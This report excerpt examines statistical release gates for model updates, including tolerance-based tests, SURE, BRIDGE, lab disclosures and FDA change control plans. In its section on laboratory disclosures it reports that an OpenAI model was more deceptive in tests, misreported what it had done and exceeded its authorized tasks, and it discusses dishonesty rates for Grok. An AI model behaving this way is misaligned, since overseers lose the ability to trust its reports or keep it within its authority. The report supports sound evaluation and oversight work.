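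The translation experiments show that the test can flag a model even when it performs better. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. Aya translated better, with an average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, of 0.297 compared with 0.168 for Llama. The test still flagged Aya in nearly all runs after only 100 samples.

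The tolerance in that experiment was the distance between Llama's scores with a simple prompt and its scores with worked examples in the prompt. This was about 0.007 for the 8B model and 0.060 for the 70B model, more than eight times as much. With the wider tolerance, the test found no difference between the larger Llama and a larger Aya model in up to 600 samples, even though Aya's BLEU score was 55% higher. The tolerance reflected how sensitive each model was to its prompt, which has little to do with how much change a user would accept.

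For a yes-or-no behavior, the distance is the absolute difference in rates multiplied by a constant, so a developer could choose ε from a margin based on harm. With graded scores, the network distance has no such direct meaning, but the test can detect an increase in very toxic responses even if the average score stays the same.

The test also can't apply different tolerances to different behaviors in one run. Richter and colleagues suggest running several tests and correcting α, which reduces false alarms but makes harm harder to detect. They recommend the test as a screening tool for deciding where to run fuller evaluations, and it is much better suited to that than to approving a release.

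### The choice of grader in SURE

SURE, a release gate by Han and colleagues, addresses the problem that an update can improve a model's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. It runs the old and updated versions on a fixed set of safety prompts, applies a declared grader policy and compares the paired verdicts with an exact test. It returns "release", "block" or "escalate", and an audit card that lists the paired counts, the assumptions about the grader, how sensitive the decision is to the choice of test, and a comparison with human labels.

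SURE appears to test for harm rather than non-inferiority. Its abstract specifies no margin, and a rejection by the exact test counts against the update, whereas rejecting the null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test would count in the update's favor.

Han and colleagues evaluated ten pairs of models under 12 policies, each with a single grader. The exact test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Other paired tests agreed with it in 95 of 96 comparisons.

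The choice of grader mattered far more. The number of policies that blocked an update ranged from none to 11 of 12. Some of this variation is expected because some updates are worse than others. But no update was blocked by all 12 policies, so every update that was blocked under one policy was not blocked under at least one other. If each of the 56 rejections counts as a block, this applies to at least six updates, since none was blocked more than 11 times. For most of the updates, a developer could therefore have avoided a block by choosing a different grader.

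The human audit suggests that some of the graders were at fault. Five annotators labeled 300 cases without knowing which model or policy each came from, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' κ = 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Han and colleagues report that the audit identified policies that were stable but uninformative. A grader that calls nearly every response safe is consistent, but its Youden index is close to zero. Repeating the grading wouldn't reveal the problem because the grader would give the same answers.

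The "escalate" verdict is useful because test results are often inconclusive. In a non-inferiority gate, a developer could release a candidate if the whole confidence interval for d is below the margin, block it if the whole interval is above, and escalate it otherwise. The flattery test with 500 cases per model, a four-point margin and an interval from −1.9 to +5.9 points would lead to escalation because the interval includes the margin. The gate keeps its protection only if escalation means collecting more evidence. If managers usually approve escalated candidates, the gate reverts to the no-detected-harm rule.

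*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, also refers some cases to people. It applies fixed checks to each test case and returns "promote", "manual review", "block" or "not evaluable". The decision depends only on the new version's results, with no comparison to an incumbent. One leaked password or forbidden phrase blocks the whole release. Under this zero-failure rule, a single mistaken finding by a critical check can block a good release.

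### Gates that require an improvement

BRIDGE addresses a different failure, which can occur when a developer tries many changes, picks the one with the best validation score, and deploys it if it beats the current model on the same data. The best score is partly luck. Across Sunaryono's five datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted this way were "false improvements", meaning they did no better than the current model on held-out data. Most had tiny validation gains. Among accepted updates that gained at most half a point, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those that gained more than two points.

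BRIDGE separates the data that choose an update from the data that judge it:

1. Split 1,800 labeled examples into three parts.
2. Choose the best of 173 model configurations on two parts and test it on the third.
3. Repeat until each part has served as the test, and pool the results.
4. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times and find the 5th percentile of the gain.
5. Accept the update if that percentile is above 0.5 percentage points.

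BRIDGE uses a superiority test with a margin, so an equally good candidate should almost never pass. This makes it stricter than a non-inferiority test, but also less direct. After accepting an update, BRIDGE chooses the configuration again using all 1,800 examples, so the deployed model may differ from the ones it tested. Sunaryono therefore treats the percentile as a decision score rather than a confidence bound.

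On 11 datasets that played no part in its design, BRIDGE reduced the share of false improvements among accepted updates from 19.1% to 1.1%. It also accepted fewer updates with gains above the margin, about 25 per 100 decisions compared with about 60 for the simple rule. An ordinary holdout, which reserves part of the labeled data to judge the chosen update, kept the share of false improvements nearly as low (1.3% or 3.2%, depending on the split), but it accepted only 14 to 17 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 26 for BRIDGE. BRIDGE's main advantage over a holdout is therefore that it wastes less data.

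The clinical evaluation used existing records for 12 tasks, including mammography, intensive care and health surveys, with 200 runs per task. It measured net benefit, counting one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. Under the simple rule, 20.0% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted.

That result is uncertain, partly because two health surveys supplied eight of the tasks and all of the simple rule's false improvements. The 95% interval for the reduction is 4.5 to 40.3 points with the task as the unit of analysis, but 0.0 to 31.9 points with the six data sources as the unit (p = 0.17). Sunaryono's earlier run of the evaluation, which used a different measure, failed its preset criterion.

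The accepted updates would have had trouble passing separate non-inferiority tests. Per 1,000 patients, they correctly flagged 90.9 more people and falsely flagged 197.0 more, raising the total flagged from 98 to 386. Specificity must therefore have fallen by at least 19.7 points on average, far beyond any usual margin. If four false flags offset one correct flag, the net benefit is 90.9 − 197.0/4, or about 42 correctly flagged patients per 1,000. Whether the updates were an improvement depends entirely on that exchange rate. Part of the change came from correcting the original model's cut-off, which nobody had set with this clinical aim in mind.

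All of these models were conventional classifiers for tabular data, so the study offers no direct evidence about sycophancy or tone. *The Frontier Must Grow* applies a similar gate to a language model with 4 billion parameters, requiring a significant improvement at the 5% level in an exact paired test. The test counts related tasks as one. A candidate with no losses needs at least five wins to pass, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%.

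The same gate limits the loss of accuracy on every earlier release's test set to five points. It again applies the limit to the point estimate, so a candidate that is truly five points worse on one of those sets would meet the limit on that set about half the time. The gate's rule for missing results is better, because it counts any required check that nobody measured as a failure. If OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a required check in April 2025, such a rule would have stopped the GPT-4o update until someone tested for it.

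### What laboratories disclose

After that episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioral problems, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. But it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

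OpenAI did not let that gain make up for the losses. An all-must-pass rule would have produced the same outcome, but OpenAI may not have used one. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting its work. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, describes these as two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. The three news accounts give no rate, margin, number of test cases or confidence interval, so the bar could have been a margin, an absolute limit or a judgment. Jain's remark that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment suggests that judgment played some part.

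OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant earlier in the year despite acknowledging regressions on sexual content and self-harm. There may be good reason to treat the two models differently, since an agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage than a chatbot that writes a disallowed story. But OpenAI published no margin for either model, so outsiders can't check whether it applied a consistent standard.

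xAI has published a number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, the 1,000-question test behind the deception scores reported earlier for Grok. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.49. That meets the limit as a point estimate, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.52, so it would fail if xAI required the bound to be below one half. The limit is also absolute. Grok 4 had scored 0.43, and its successor could become six points more deceptive without crossing it.

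A limit on a benchmark score also does not show how often users will encounter the behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) consider this a weakness of most pre-release evaluations and propose simulating a model's deployment to predict its safety.

### Criteria that a regulator approves first

Medical device regulation comes closer to having a release gate whose terms an outside party has accepted in advance. When Feng and colleagues studied automatic approval, the FDA had only proposed letting manufacturers update AI software under an agreed protocol. Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve such protocols, called predetermined change control plans, in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

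A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing protocol includes acceptance criteria. The manufacturer can use the plan to release an update without a new application, but only if the update is within the plan and meets the criteria.

Fixing the criteria in advance doesn't make them non-inferiority criteria. Suppose a program detects 95% of strokes and its plan requires every update to detect at least 90%. An update that detects 92% could pass, although it misses 60% more strokes than the authorized version. A non-inferiority criterion with a margin of two percentage points would require the lower confidence bound on the change in sensitivity to be above −2 percentage points. The plan would also have to name the comparator to guard against creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive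 updates.

Such plans work best for narrow products and foreseeable changes, like retraining a stroke detector on more scans. A new version of a general-purpose language model can change in ways nobody listed beforehand. Its developer could still agree with an outside evaluator on margins for the known behaviors before testing begins, and submit any unexpected change for separate review.
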